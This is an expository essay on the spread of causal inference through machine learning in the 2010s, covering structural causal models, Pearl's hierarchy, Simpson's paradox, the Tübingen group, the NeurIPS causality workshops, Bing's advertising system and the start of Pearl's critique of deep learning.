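# How causal inference spread through machine learning in the late 2010s, and how fairness and safety researchers came to use it

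## What can a causal model answer that a predictor cannot?

Causal inference is the study of how to work out what causes what, and by how much, from data and assumptions about how the data arose. Machine learning researchers build programs that improve with data, mostly by fitting a function to past examples and using it to predict new ones. In the late 2010s, some of them took up the tools of causal inference, as did two smaller groups, one working on the fairness of automated decisions and the other on the safety of AI systems. The main tools are structural causal models, their graphs, and rules for calculating the effects of an action.

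*From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) gives a toy example of two genes whose activity correlates equally strongly with a trait of an organism. Gene A is a cause of the trait. Gene B is not, but it correlates with the trait because a third factor drives both. A predictor, meaning any program that estimates one variable from others it observes, can use either gene to guess the trait. But a biologist who wants to change the trait needs to know which gene is a cause, because switching off gene A will change the trait and switching off gene B will not.

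### Equations, graphs and interventions

A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of equations, one per variable, that give each variable as a function of its direct causes and of unobserved background factors. Take patients who arrive at a hospital with some illness. Let Z be 1 if the illness is severe and 0 if it is mild, let X be 1 if the doctor gives a certain treatment, and let Y be 1 if the patient recovers. One SCM for these patients is:

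Z := f(U_Z),  X := g(Z, U_X),  Y := h(X, Z, U_Y)

The U terms stand for everything the model leaves out, such as a patient's genes or a doctor's habits. A probability distribution over the U terms completes the model, and the equations turn that distribution into one over Z, X and Y. The sign ":=" marks an assignment, as in a computer program. Unlike an equation in ordinary algebra, the last equation can't be rearranged to give X in terms of Y, because recovery does not cause treatment.

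The model's causal graph has an arrow to each variable from every other variable in its equation. Here the arrows are Z → X, Z → Y and X → Y. Z is a confounder, a common cause of treatment and recovery that would make the two correlate even if the treatment did nothing. The graph shows each variable's direct causes but not the form of the functions. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) points out that the knowledge in such a graph lies in its missing arrows, each of which represents the claim that one variable has no direct effect on another.

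Most work also assumes that the graph has no cycles and that the background factors are independent of one another. Independence is a strong assumption because it rules out any hidden confounder. An unmeasured common cause of two variables would make their background factors dependent. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, warn that authors use the name "structural causal model" both with and without the independence assumption.

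An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside. In the model, one replaces that variable's equation with a constant. Pearl writes this as do(X = 1), or do(x) for short. In the graph, the intervention cuts every arrow into X, so severity no longer affects who gets the treatment. A randomised trial does much the same thing physically, by using a coin toss instead of the doctor's judgement. Keeping all the other equations unchanged is an assumption, and it can fail. Wang and colleagues give the example of a treatment that changes how patients behave or how staff record the outcome, which changes the equation for Y.

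A dice game from Bareinboim and colleagues shows how observing differs from intervening. Someone rolls two dice and announces only their sum and their difference. If the sum is 2, both dice show one, so the difference must be zero. Suppose instead that the announcer lies and reports a sum of 2 whatever the dice show. The chance of a zero difference is then one in six, the same as for any roll of two dice. In symbols, P(difference = 0 | sum = 2) is 1, while P(difference = 0 | do(sum = 2)) is 1/6.

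### Three levels of question

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions into a hierarchy of three levels. The lowest level is association, or seeing, with questions such as "What does a symptom tell me about a disease?" These are typically written P(y | x), the probability of y among cases where one observes x. The second level is intervention, or doing, with questions such as "If I take aspirin, will my headache go?" These are written P(y | do(x)). The highest level is counterfactuals, questions about what would have happened to the same case had some variable been different, such as "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" These are written P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that Y would have been y under x, given that x′ and y′ in fact occurred.

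A model that can answer questions at one level can also answer those at lower levels, but not necessarily those at higher ones. Pearl later based an argument against deep learning on this ordering. Bareinboim and colleagues place supervised learning, which fits a model to labelled examples, at the level of association. They place reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting and receiving rewards, at the level of intervention. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) keeps the same table but lists multi-armed bandits, a simple form of learning by trial, at the intervention level.

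Bareinboim and colleagues proved that data at one level, however plentiful, almost never settle everything at the levels above. For an SCM drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models, the probability is zero that its observational facts determine all its interventional ones, or that its interventional facts determine all its counterfactual ones. Exceptions exist, such as a model in which Y simply copies X. Causal inference from observational data is still possible, but the analyst has to add assumptions to the data, and a causal graph is one way of writing them down.

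### A treatment that looks harmful

Suppose that half of the hospital's patients are severely ill. Doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. Severe cases recover with probability 0.5 if treated and 0.4 if not, and mild cases with probability 0.9 if treated and 0.8 if not. The figures for a thousand patients are as follows.

| | Treated | Of whom recover | Untreated | Of whom recover |
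|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Mild | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| All | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 360 (72%) |

The treatment raises the chance of recovery by ten points in both groups, yet the overall recovery rate is 0.58 for treated patients and 0.72 for untreated ones. A predictor given only X would correctly output these two numbers. For an insurer who knows only that a patient was treated, her chance of recovery is 0.58. The number is low because four in five treated patients were severely ill to begin with.

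What would happen if doctors treated everyone is a different quantity. With the graph above, one can compute it from the same data by the adjustment formula:

P(Y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(Y | x, z) P(z)

The formula weights the recovery rate at each level of severity by how common that level is among all patients. For treatment this gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.70. For no treatment it gives 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60. The difference changes from an apparent loss of fourteen percentage points to a gain of ten. The ordinary conditional probability P(Y | x) instead weights by P(z | x), the share of patients at each severity level among those who got that treatment. The two weights differ because the intervention breaks the link between severity and treatment.

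Reversals of this kind, known as Simpson's paradox, occur in real data. Bonovas and Piovani (2023), in *Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research*, revisit a comparison of two kidney stone treatments, with 350 patients in each arm. Open surgery succeeded in 78.0% of cases and a less invasive procedure in 82.6%. But open surgery did better on both small stones (93.1% against 86.7%) and large ones (73.0% against 68.8%). Surgeons had used open surgery mostly on large stones. Applying the adjustment formula to the published counts, on the assumption that stone size is the only confounder, gives success rates of about 83% for open surgery and 78% for the less invasive procedure.

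A more accurate predictor does not necessarily solve the problem. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023), by van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, describes a hypothetical clinic that wants to cut back on radiotherapy for end-stage cancer because of the side effects. The clinic builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, and reserves the therapy for patients with the better outlook, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the clinic now treats the patients who gain nothing and turns away those who would have benefited. The patients turned away die sooner, as the model predicted, and the model's measured ability to tell the two groups apart improves.

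Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that such cases are not isolated exceptions, at least in a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature and a clinic that treated either everybody or nobody before it had the model. They also prove that if the predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies both before and after the clinic starts to use the model, then the model has made no difference to outcomes and is useless for choosing treatments.

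### Which variables to adjust for

Splitting the data by a measured variable is not always correct. If the numbers in the table above stayed the same, but Z were a complication that the treatment causes and doctors record a day after deciding to treat, the arrow between X and Z would be reversed. Nothing would then confound treatment and recovery, so 0.58 and 0.72 would be the true recovery rates with and without treatment, and the treatment would be harmful. The same table can therefore support opposite advice, and choosing between the two requires the causal graph.

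D-separation is a rule for tracing how association travels through larger graphs. A path is any sequence of arrows that links two variables, whichever way the arrows point. In a chain A → M → B or a fork A ← M → B, association passes along the path unless one conditions on M, which means comparing only cases with the same value of M. A collider, A → M ← B, blocks the path unless one conditions on M or on anything M affects. For example, two dice are independent, but among throws that total seven, the value of one die determines the value of the other. If a set of variables blocks every path between A and B, it d-separates them, and A and B must then be independent given that set, whatever the form of the equations. This holds for any graph without cycles whose background factors are independent.

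The rule derives independences in the data from a graph, but inferring the graph from the data is less reliable. A chain and a fork imply the same independence, so we cannot tell A → M → B from A ← M → B by observation alone. An independence in the data also doesn't prove that an arrow is missing. For example, Schölkopf and von Kügelgen give a linear model in which one variable affects another both directly and through a third, and the two effects cancel exactly.

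*The Mathematics of Causal Inference* (Pearl, 2013) uses d-separation to state when the adjustment formula is valid. Adjusting for a set of variables is enough if the set contains no effect of X and blocks every "back-door" path, meaning every path between X and Y that has an arrow pointing into X. Severity at admission meets both conditions in the first story, but the later complication in the second story does not.

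The test also casts doubt on another example from Bonovas and Piovani. Across eight Dutch hospitals, 3.3% of patients on preventive antibiotics developed urinary tract infections, against 4.6% of the others. But patients on antibiotics did worse both in hospitals with infection rates up to 2.5% (1.8% against 0.7%) and in those with higher rates (13.3% against 6.5%). Bonovas and Piovani treat the hospital as a confounder, which is plausible, but the hospitals are grouped by infection rate, which is the outcome being studied. If the antibiotics work, they help to move a hospital into the low-rate group. The grouping is then partly an effect of the treatment, so it is not clear that the figures for the separate groups are the ones to trust.

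The three rewriting rules of the do-calculus can sometimes turn an expression containing do(x) into one that researchers can estimate from observational data, even when no measured set of variables passes the back-door test. Pearl reports that the rules are complete, meaning that if they fail, no other method will succeed without stronger assumptions.

All of this assumes the graph is correct. A wrong graph will give a precise but wrong answer, and the data can only partly check the graph. The hospital graph has an arrow between every pair of its three variables, so it implies no independence, and no observational dataset on those variables could refute it. Pearl (2009) makes the general point in *Causal inference in statistics* that every causal conclusion from observational data rests on some causal assumption that such data cannot test.

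### What would have happened

Counterfactuals need the equations themselves, and their calculation takes three steps. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen work through them in a model with two equations:

X := U_X,  Y := 3X + U_Y

Both background factors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. X could be a dose and Y a response. In one case, we observe X = 2 and Y = 6.5. What would Y have been if X had been 1?

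The first step, abduction, infers the background factors from what happened. U_X must be 2, and since 6.5 = 3 × 2 + U_Y, U_Y must be 0.5. The second step, action, replaces the equation for X with X := 1. The third, prediction, runs the altered model with the inferred background factors, which gives Y = 3 × 1 + 0.5 = 3.5. The interventional question is instead what Y will be if we set X to 1 in a new case. We have no observation of that case from which to infer U_Y, so the answer is a distribution with mean 3 and variance 1. The counterfactual answer is more precise because it uses what we observed in the original case. In most models, the evidence does not fully determine the background factors, so abduction gives a probability distribution over them.

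Interventional and counterfactual questions can have very different answers. Wang and colleagues borrow an example in which someone offers you $10,000 for correctly guessing a coin flip. You guess heads and lose. On average, a policy of guessing tails wins no more than a policy of guessing heads, so the interventional effect of switching is zero. The counterfactual effect is $10,000, because guessing tails would have won the flip you lost.

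Even experiments can't settle some causal questions. Bareinboim and colleagues construct two models of a treatment that give the same results for every observation and every possible trial. In both, the recovery rate is 50% with or without the treatment. In the first model, the treatment affects nobody. In the second, it saves half of the patients and kills the other half, so the average effect is zero. A treated patient who died would have died anyway under the first model, but would have lived without the treatment under the second. Deciding whether the treatment is to blame for her death therefore requires knowing which model is true, which can't be established by any trial of the treatment.

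For this reason some critics regard counterfactuals as unscientific, or at least suspect. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen acknowledge the objection but reply only that people seem to reason this way from early childhood. That is a fair description of how people think, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a counterfactual is only as good as the equations behind it, and those equations go beyond what data can confirm.

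### Potential outcomes

Many statisticians and epidemiologists do causal inference without drawing a graph. In the potential outcomes framework, each patient has two potential outcomes from the start, Y(1) with treatment and Y(0) without it, and the effect on that patient is the difference between them. Nobody observes both, so estimating effects becomes a missing data problem. To estimate the average effect, the analyst assumes that among patients with the same measured characteristics, who gets the treatment is unrelated to either potential outcome. This assumption, called conditional ignorability, leads to the same adjustment formula as before, provided that each kind of patient has some chance of being treated and some chance of not being treated, and that one patient's treatment does not affect another's outcome.

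The two formalisms largely translate into each other. A patient's Y(1) is the value an SCM gives for Y under do(X = 1) with that patient's background factors. A set of variables that passes the back-door test also guarantees ignorability, and Pearl considers this a strong reason to draw the graph, because he thinks ignorability is very hard to judge directly. Wang and colleagues see advantages in both formalisms. Potential outcomes require fewer assumptions, because the analyst need not model how every variable arises, and they suit studies that rely mainly on randomisation. An SCM with independent background factors assumes more, including relations between a patient's outcomes under incompatible treatments, which no experiment could check. These extra assumptions let it answer some counterfactual questions that weaker models leave open.

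Algorithmic fairness researchers study when automated decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job interview, discriminate by race, sex or another protected attribute, and how to prevent it. AI safety researchers study how AI systems might act against the intentions of the people who build and use them, and how to design systems that do not.

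## How did causality gain a place at NeurIPS?

Causality was a minor topic at NeurIPS before 2011, but from 2016 to 2021 the conference hosted at least one workshop on it every year. Part of the story comes from Bernhard Schölkopf, who recalls in *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) how his research group in Tübingen, Germany, took up the subject. He calls his account "personal and thus biased". Papers and conference records from the time confirm many of his dates but can't confirm his judgements about who influenced whom.

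### The Tübingen group

Schölkopf first noticed Judea Pearl's work in 2001, when both spoke at a symposium on computing and statistics. Pearl was giving a mathematical form to questions that Schölkopf had thought of as philosophy. But Schölkopf's own field, kernel methods, was taking off, and he did not pursue the subject. (Kernel methods build predictors from a measure of how similar two data points are.)

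In 2004, Dominik Janzing, a friend from Schölkopf's student days, brought him back to causality. Janzing worked on quantum information and had discussed causality in a course he taught in Karlsruhe. One of his students, Xiaohai Sun, wanted to do a doctorate on it, and Janzing asked Schölkopf to co-supervise. Schölkopf thought this was risky and discussed it at length with Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory, before agreeing. Janzing joined the laboratory in 2007. Jonas Peters, Joris Mooij and Kun Zhang, who all went on to work on causality, also joined.

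In December 2008, Janzing and Schölkopf ran a NeurIPS workshop in Whistler, Canada, with Isabelle Guyon, who had come to causality through the problem of choosing a predictor's input variables. In their announcement, *Causality*, the three wrote that neither machine learning nor statistics had fully embraced causal modelling, and they asked participants to bring datasets and problems for one another to solve. Pearl and the statistician Philip Dawid both contributed papers to the proceedings, which Guyon and colleagues edited. Dawid's was titled "Beware of the DAG!" (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a graph of arrows with no cycles.) The introduction to the proceedings, *Causality* (2010), reports a lively debate about whether to separate the idea of causality from the graphical models that then dominated the field.

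The group also helped organise a 2009 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. There, Janzing, Lauritzen and Schölkopf (2010) repeated the complaint about both fields in *Machine learning approaches to statistical dependences and causality*. Schölkopf writes that the seminar made his group part of the causality community, and that it was where he first met Peter Spirtes, a pioneer of methods for inferring causal graphs from data.

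### Independent causal mechanisms

Until then, the group had mostly used machine learning to answer causal questions. Around 2009 or 2010, its members began to ask whether causal knowledge could improve machine learning. Schölkopf mentions an old story, which he calls an urban legend, about a neural network trained to classify tanks. The network had instead learned to detect the weather or the time of day in the photographs, which happened to differ between the types of tank, so it would have failed on photographs taken in other conditions. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on.

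NeurIPS, then called NIPS, invited Schölkopf to give its Posner lecture in 2011. That November, he and Janzing spent a week in a holiday house in the Black Forest, where they finished a draft that they soon put online as *Robust Learning via Cause-Effect Models* (2011). The abstract of the lecture, *From kernels to causal inference* (2011), offers some initial thoughts on how causal methods could help with covariate shift and semi-supervised learning.

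Both ideas rest on the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which holds that the process behind the data consists of autonomous parts that do not inform or influence one another. With one cause C and one effect E, the parts are the distribution of the cause, P(C), and the mechanism that produces the effect, P(E | C). Either part can change while the other stays fixed, and knowing one gives no information about the other.

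Schölkopf's example is the altitude A and average temperature T of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. One can split their joint distribution in two ways:

P(A, T) = P(A) P(T | A) = P(T) P(A | T)

The two countries have stations at different altitudes, so P(A) differs. But the physics that makes high places cold is the same, so P(T | A) should be similar, and a model of it learned in Austria should work in Switzerland. The second split has no such stable part. Altitude and temperature are strongly correlated; the principle is only that the distribution of altitudes contains no information about how altitude affects temperature.

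This is an assumption, which *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) defends for natural mechanisms that operate the same way whatever their input. It is less plausible when people choose the input because they know the mechanism. If doctors mostly prescribe doses that they know to work, the distribution of doses does contain information about how patients respond.

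Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of a model's inputs that leaves P(output | input) alone. The principle gives a reason to expect this when a model predicts an effect from its cause. However, many machine learning tasks run the other way. A person who intends to write a 7 produces an image of a 7, and a program that reads handwriting infers the intention from the image. Schölkopf and colleagues call this anticausal prediction. By Bayes' rule,

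P(C | E) = P(E | C) P(C) / P(E)

so the correct prediction changes whenever the causes become more or less common. If a new batch of forms contains more 7s, for example, an ambiguous stroke is more likely to be a 7 than before, although people's handwriting is the same.

### When unlabelled data should help

The lecture also included a testable prediction about semi-supervised learning. This method combines a few labelled examples, which give both the input X and the correct output Y, with many unlabelled ones, which give only X. It is attractive because labelling usually takes human work. The aim is to estimate P(Y | X), but unlabelled examples improve our knowledge of P(X), so they can help only if P(X) contains information about P(Y | X).

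Under the principle, if X causes Y, P(X) contains no information about P(Y | X), so unlabelled data should be useless. If Y causes X, the independent parts are P(Y) and P(X | Y). P(X) and P(Y | X) are both calculated from those two parts, so one will generally contain information about the other.

Suppose a clinic wants to use the level of a substance in the blood to tell which of two illnesses a patient has. The illness causes the level, and the levels of a thousand undiagnosed patients form two clusters. One diagnosed patient in each cluster may be enough to classify all the others. Now suppose the clinic wants to use the dose of a drug to predict recovery. A list of a thousand doses shows which doses are common, but not how they affect recovery.

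A simple calculation shows the same asymmetry. Let C be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let E = C². The fraction of E values below any number e is √e, which is also the formula for recovering C from E. Someone who knew that C was evenly spread and that E rises with C could therefore learn to predict C perfectly from unlabelled values of E. But they could not learn from values of C alone that E is the square of C. Schölkopf traces the general result to work he did with Povilas Daniušis and others in 2010. They defined a measure of dependence between the input's distribution and the rule that links input to output, and showed that if this measure is zero in the causal direction, it is positive in the reverse direction.

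After the lecture, Schölkopf and colleagues tested the prediction on results that others had already published. They sorted datasets by whether the inputs were mainly causes of the output ("causal") or whether at least one input was an effect of the output or shared a hidden common cause with it ("anticausal or confounded"). They set aside the datasets they could not classify. The results came from three sources:

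- A book chapter compared 11 semi-supervised methods with two ordinary classifiers on eight datasets, using 100 labelled examples. Unlabelled data did not significantly help on the one causal dataset, but helped on most of the anticausal or confounded ones.
- Another study applied self-training, in which a classifier labels new examples and learns from its own labels, to six classifiers and 26 datasets. It brought no significant gain on the three causal datasets, and a gain on several of the anticausal or confounded ones.
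- A third study predicted numerical outputs on 31 datasets. Unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven anticausal datasets (p = 0.0156), and usually made little difference on the nine causal ones (p = 0.6523).

The pattern fits the prediction, but the evidence is thin, with only 13 causal datasets in all. Schölkopf and colleagues classified the datasets themselves and call their categories subjective, although for the third study they classified them before the analysis. The first set of results came from a book that Schölkopf had co-edited in 2006, so he may have known them when he formed the hypothesis. The p-value of 0.0156 is the lowest that a two-sided test of this kind can give with seven datasets. The p-value of 0.6523 does not show that unlabelled data are useless in causal problems, because a test on nine datasets could easily miss a small benefit. The researchers call the analysis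 preliminary.

Later work extended the idea more than it tested it. *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) considers predictions from causes and effects together, such as predicting an illness from both risk factors and symptoms. The useful information is then in how the effects are distributed given the causes. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (2021) applies the prediction to language tasks, where Schölkopf and von Kügelgen report similar results. *On Causality in Domain Adaptation and Semi-Supervised Learning* (2022) analyses the question mathematically for models with a fixed number of parameters, and concludes that unlabelled data are always useful in anticausal learning. But in *Semi-Supervised Learning under General Causal Models*, Moore, Shim and colleagues (2025) write that nobody fully understands why unlabelled data help,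 and that the causal relations between inputs and labels in real applications can be more complex than a single arrow.

Pearl e-mailed Schölkopf in March 2012: "I watched the video of your super-lecture at nips. A miracle." Schölkopf thinks the lecture probably helped causality enter the mainstream of machine learning. *Causal modeling & machine learning* (2014), the call for a workshop in Beijing that year, provides some evidence for this. It lists semi-supervised learning and adaptation to new data as tasks that causal information had been shown to help. But the call appeared on the Tübingen institute's own website, so it shows only that the group kept promoting the idea and can't establish that outsiders had adopted it.

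### An advertising system as a causal graph

Meanwhile, causal models were reaching industry. In March 2011, Léon Bottou, a deep learning researcher then at Microsoft, asked Schölkopf to send him a strong causality student as an intern. Peters went, and he, Bottou and colleagues wrote *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012), which describes the system that placed advertisements on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. The paper appeared in a journal in 2013.

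When a user typed a query, the system estimated the probability of a click for each advertisement, multiplied it by the advertiser's bid, and used the results to decide which ones to show and where. These choices affected what users clicked, what advertisers bid later, and what data the system learned from next. An engineer who wanted to change the click model therefore had to predict the effect of an intervention.

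Bottou and colleagues showed that the raw data could be misleading. They counted clicks on the second advertisement on 2,000 result pages where the top advertisement had a low estimated click probability and on 2,000 where it had a high one.

| Estimate for the top advertisement | All pages | Second advertisement's estimate low | Second advertisement's estimate high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6.2% | 5.1% | 18.1% |
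| High | 7.5% | 4.8% | 15.6% |

Overall, the second advertisement got more clicks when the top one was strong, but within each group it got fewer. The likely confounder is the user's intention, because people who are shopping click more on everything. A model that accounted for the top advertisement would probably predict clicks on the second one more accurately. But it would give many second advertisements lower scores, which would move them to the side of the page, where fewer people look. Bottou and colleagues expect that the more accurate model would probably lose money, but they add that unknown confounders could reverse even this conclusion.

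They therefore wrote the system as an SCM with eight equations, for the query, the eligible advertisements, the bids, the scores, the final selection, the prices, the clicks and the revenue. The engineers knew most of the equations because they had built the system, but they did not know how users choose what to search for or click on.

The question was how the system would have performed in the past if a different model had produced the scores. If the old system chose its scores partly at random and recorded the probabilities, the answer can come from old data by a method called importance sampling. To estimate the average number of clicks per page, one computes

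(1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ × P*(qᵢ | xᵢ, aᵢ) / P(qᵢ | xᵢ, aᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the number of clicks on page i, qᵢ the scores, xᵢ the query and aᵢ the eligible advertisements. P is the old system's probability of producing those scores and P* the new system's. If the new system is three times as likely as the old one to produce the scores behind some page, that page counts three times. The formula needs no other probabilities because, under the causal graph, the probability of everything that happens on a page is a product with one factor for each equation, and the two systems differ only in the factor for the scores. The other factors, including the unknown one for users' clicks, cancel in the ratio of the new system's probability to the old one's.

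The same weighting can be used to find the effect of treatment on the thousand hospital patients described earlier. Doctors treated severe cases with probability 0.8 and mild ones with probability 0.2. To estimate how many patients would recover if doctors treated everyone, we count each of the 200 treated severe patients who recovered 1/0.8 times, and each of the 90 treated mild patients who recovered 1/0.2 times. That makes 250 + 450 = 700 recoveries per thousand, or 0.70, which matches the result from the adjustment formula.

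Despite the word "counterfactual" in the paper's title, this is a question about interventions in Pearl's hierarchy, because the method estimates an average over many pages rather than what one particular user would have done. The same is true of much of the later work on "counterfactual learning" from records of past decisions.

Bottou and colleagues largely follow Pearl's framework, but they avoid his do-calculus for the estimates because it often combines estimated probabilities in ways that magnify their errors, especially when the new system would do things that the old one rarely did. Importance sampling also becomes unreliable in that situation, because a few pages get enormous weights. But the researchers could see the problem in the weights, cap them, and calculate how uncertain the answer was.

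The method also assumes that what happens on one page does not affect the next. This is only roughly true, since a system can raise revenue today by showing so many advertisements that users leave. Bottou and colleagues recommend tracking other measures, such as human ratings of relevance, to detect this. They also propose a way to estimate how advertisers would adjust their bids after a very small change to the system, but say their wider programme for modelling such reactions is unfinished.

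Bottou and colleagues also view causation differently from Schölkopf, who describes causal mechanisms as properties of nature. They treat causation as a way of reasoning, and accept an untestable causal statement if it is a step towards a conclusion that an experiment could check.

### From logged decisions to yearly workshops

The *NIPS 2013 Workshop on Causality* (2013) drew on both lines of work. Its organisers cited Bottou's small random interventions as a cheap way to experiment on a running system. They also held a competition to tell cause from effect from samples of two variables alone, using hundreds of real pairs from fields such as climatology and economics. They complained that researchers mostly tested new causal algorithms on toy problems, but admitted that pairs with a known answer might not resemble the cases where people need one.

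From 2016, a series of workshops focused on decisions. Silva, Shawe-Taylor and colleagues brought together researchers from machine learning, statistics, engineering and the medical and social sciences at *What If?*, held in Barcelona in December (call for papers, 2016). The organisers' examples included what passengers would do if some railway lines closed, and what would happen in a cell if some of its genes stopped working. Two of the organisers, Adith Swaminathan and Thorsten Joachims, worked on learning from logged decisions, meaning records of what a system did and how users responded. *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016) presents a dataset for this purpose, released the same month with help from Criteo, an advertising company. The paper's reference list begins with Bottou's paper.

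The 2017 workshop, *From 'What If?' To 'What Next?'*, made the connection to treatment effects explicit. Its organisers listed several methods that combined machine learning with causal inference, among them doubly robust estimation. To estimate the average outcome if everyone received a treatment, this method computes for each person

m(x) + t × (y − m(x)) / e(x)

and averages the results. Here m(x) is a model's prediction of the outcome under treatment for a person with characteristics x, e(x) is the probability that such a person gets the treatment, t is 1 for those who got it and 0 for the rest, and y is the actual outcome. If m is correct, the second term averages to zero. If m is wrong but e is correct, the second term cancels m's error on average. The estimate is therefore right if either model is right, provided there is no hidden confounder.

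Doctors and economists usually have to estimate e(x), the probability of treatment given x, but an advertising company can look it up because its own software made the random choice. People who study treatment effects and people who study logged decisions could therefore share methods, and neither group needed to draw a causal graph. The 2017 workshop ran a public competition on several gigabytes of advertising records.

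Researchers known for work on graphical models also took part, including Ilya Shpitser and David Heckerman, who gave contributed talks. The other speakers included David Sontag, Paul Hahn and Emma Brunskill, who work on health data, treatment effects and reinforcement learning. Pearl argued in his talk that machine learning without causal models faces limits that more data cannot remove.

In 2018, the two approaches had separate workshops. Swaminathan, Calauzenes and colleagues (2018) invited papers to the *Workshop on Machine Learning for Causal Inference, Counterfactual Prediction, and Autonomous Action* (CausalML) at ICML, another large machine learning conference. They were interested in systems that act, such as search engines and medical advice systems, and wrote that "causality is only a means to an end", the end being to choose the right action. Criteo supplied the data for another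 competition.

*Causal Learning* (2018), held at NeurIPS in Montreal that December, was closer to Schölkopf's interests. Its organisers blamed several failures of machine learning on a reliance on correlations. To build models that keep working when the data change, they proposed looking for relationships that stay the same across many environments. They also criticised older methods for inferring causal graphs from data, which in their view often scaled poorly and relied on untestable assumptions. They suggested that a learning system might use causal ideas without producing an explicit graph.

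The 2018 programme was nevertheless mixed. Schölkopf spoke on learning independent mechanisms, and Elias Bareinboim, who had worked with Pearl, spoke on causal reinforcement learning. Joachims co-authored two posters on learning from logged decisions, and another poster was about advertising.

The 2019 NeurIPS workshop in Vancouver was again about decisions, with questions such as what would have happened if a doctor had treated a patient differently or a website had ranked a list differently. In 2020, a workshop called Causal Discovery and Causality-Inspired Machine Learning covered both inferring causal graphs and using causal ideas in prediction.

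That year, the statistician Marloes Maathuis also gave an invited talk on causal learning at the main conference. According to AIhub's *#NeurIPS2020 invited talks round-up* (2021), she began with Simpson's paradox and the difference between predicting cancer rates among smokers and asking whether smoking causes cancer. She then explained how to estimate effects from a causal graph and, if the graph is unknown, how to propose several plausible graphs or try to learn one from the data. These topics are introductory, which suggests that she did not expect most of the audience to know them.

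In December 2021, Pearl and Schölkopf organised the workshop *Causal Inference & Machine Learning*, or WHY-21, with Bareinboim, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski. In the call for papers (2021), they asked authors to state which level of Pearl's hierarchy their work addressed. Pearl gave the keynote. Other speakers included the econometrician Victor Chernozhukov, on the bias that comes from leaving out confounders, and David Blei, on synthetic controls, a method that estimates what would have happened to a treated region without the treatment by combining data from untreated ones.

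| Year | Workshop | Main aim | Main approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Causality: Objectives and Assessment | Find causal structure in data and evaluate the methods | Mostly graphs |
| 2013 | Workshop on Causality | Design experiments and tell cause from effect | Tests on pairs of variables, small random interventions |
| 2016 | What If? | Predict the effects of interventions in complex systems | Mixed |
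| 2017 | From "What If?" To "What Next?" | Make better automatic decisions | Treatment effects and logged decisions |
| 2018 | CausalML (at ICML) | Choose the right action | Treatment effects and logged decisions |
| 2018 | Causal Learning | Build models that withstand distribution shift | Graphs and stable relationships |
| 2019 | Workshop on causal inference and decisions | Make better automatic decisions | Treatment effects and logged decisions |
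| 2020 | Causal Discovery and Causality-Inspired Machine Learning | Infer causal graphs and use causal ideas in prediction | Graphs |
| 2021 | WHY-21 | Combine causal inference with deep learning | Mostly graphs |

Schölkopf's account fits the graph-based workshops well, since he organised or spoke at several of them, but it explains less about the other workshops. He mentions Bottou's project in a footnote, but advertising gave the field large datasets, competitions and a commercial reason to care about interventions. Causality would probably have had a place at NeurIPS by 2017 even without the Posner lecture, though perhaps there would have been less interest in graphs.

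### Fairness and safety in the calls

Both 2018 calls mentioned fairness. The Causal Learning organisers wrote that models often learn accidental correlations and biases instead of the intended task, "leading to unreliable or unfair predictions", and described this as a form of confounding. The CausalML call listed "Fairness of actions and causal aspects of fairness" as one of its twelve topics. In 2021, the WHY-21 call also included fairness analysis. Fairness was still a side interest, however, and none of the 25 papers accepted for Causal Learning in 2018 had the word in its title.

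AI safety does not appear in the announcements for the 2016, 2017, 2018, 2019 and 2021 workshops, or in the programmes of Causal Learning and WHY-21, though the organisers did invite work on fairness by name. Some of the workshops' concerns were close to safety, such as self-driving cars and models that fail confidently in new conditions, but the organisers presented these as problems of reliability or good decision-making. They did not discuss systems that might act against their makers' intentions. Safety researchers could still have attended or read the papers.

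## What was Pearl's argument against machine learning without causes, and does it hold?

Between December 2017 and March 2019, Judea Pearl argued in a talk, two papers, a book and several interviews that machine learning could not reach human-level intelligence without causal models. In the 1980s he had developed Bayesian networks, an AI method that lets a computer work out, for example, that malaria is the most likely explanation for a fever in a patient back from Africa. He won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, in 2011. His argument combines a mathematical claim, which others later proved in a general form, with a forecast about AI, which has held up less well.

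### From a workshop talk to the newspapers

Pearl spoke at the NeurIPS workshop on causal inference in December 2017 and later answered the audience's questions in a blog post, *NIPS 2017: Q&A Follow-up* (2017). One question was whether deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, was more than "glorified curve-fitting". Curve-fitting aims to get as close to the data points as possible, but the questioner pointed out that deep learning researchers also work hard to avoid overfitting, in which a model matches the accidents of its training data and then does badly on new data. Pearl replied that this made no difference, because such a system still optimises some property of the data it has observed, "making no reference to the world outside the data". It therefore stays at the level of association, the lowest of his three levels.

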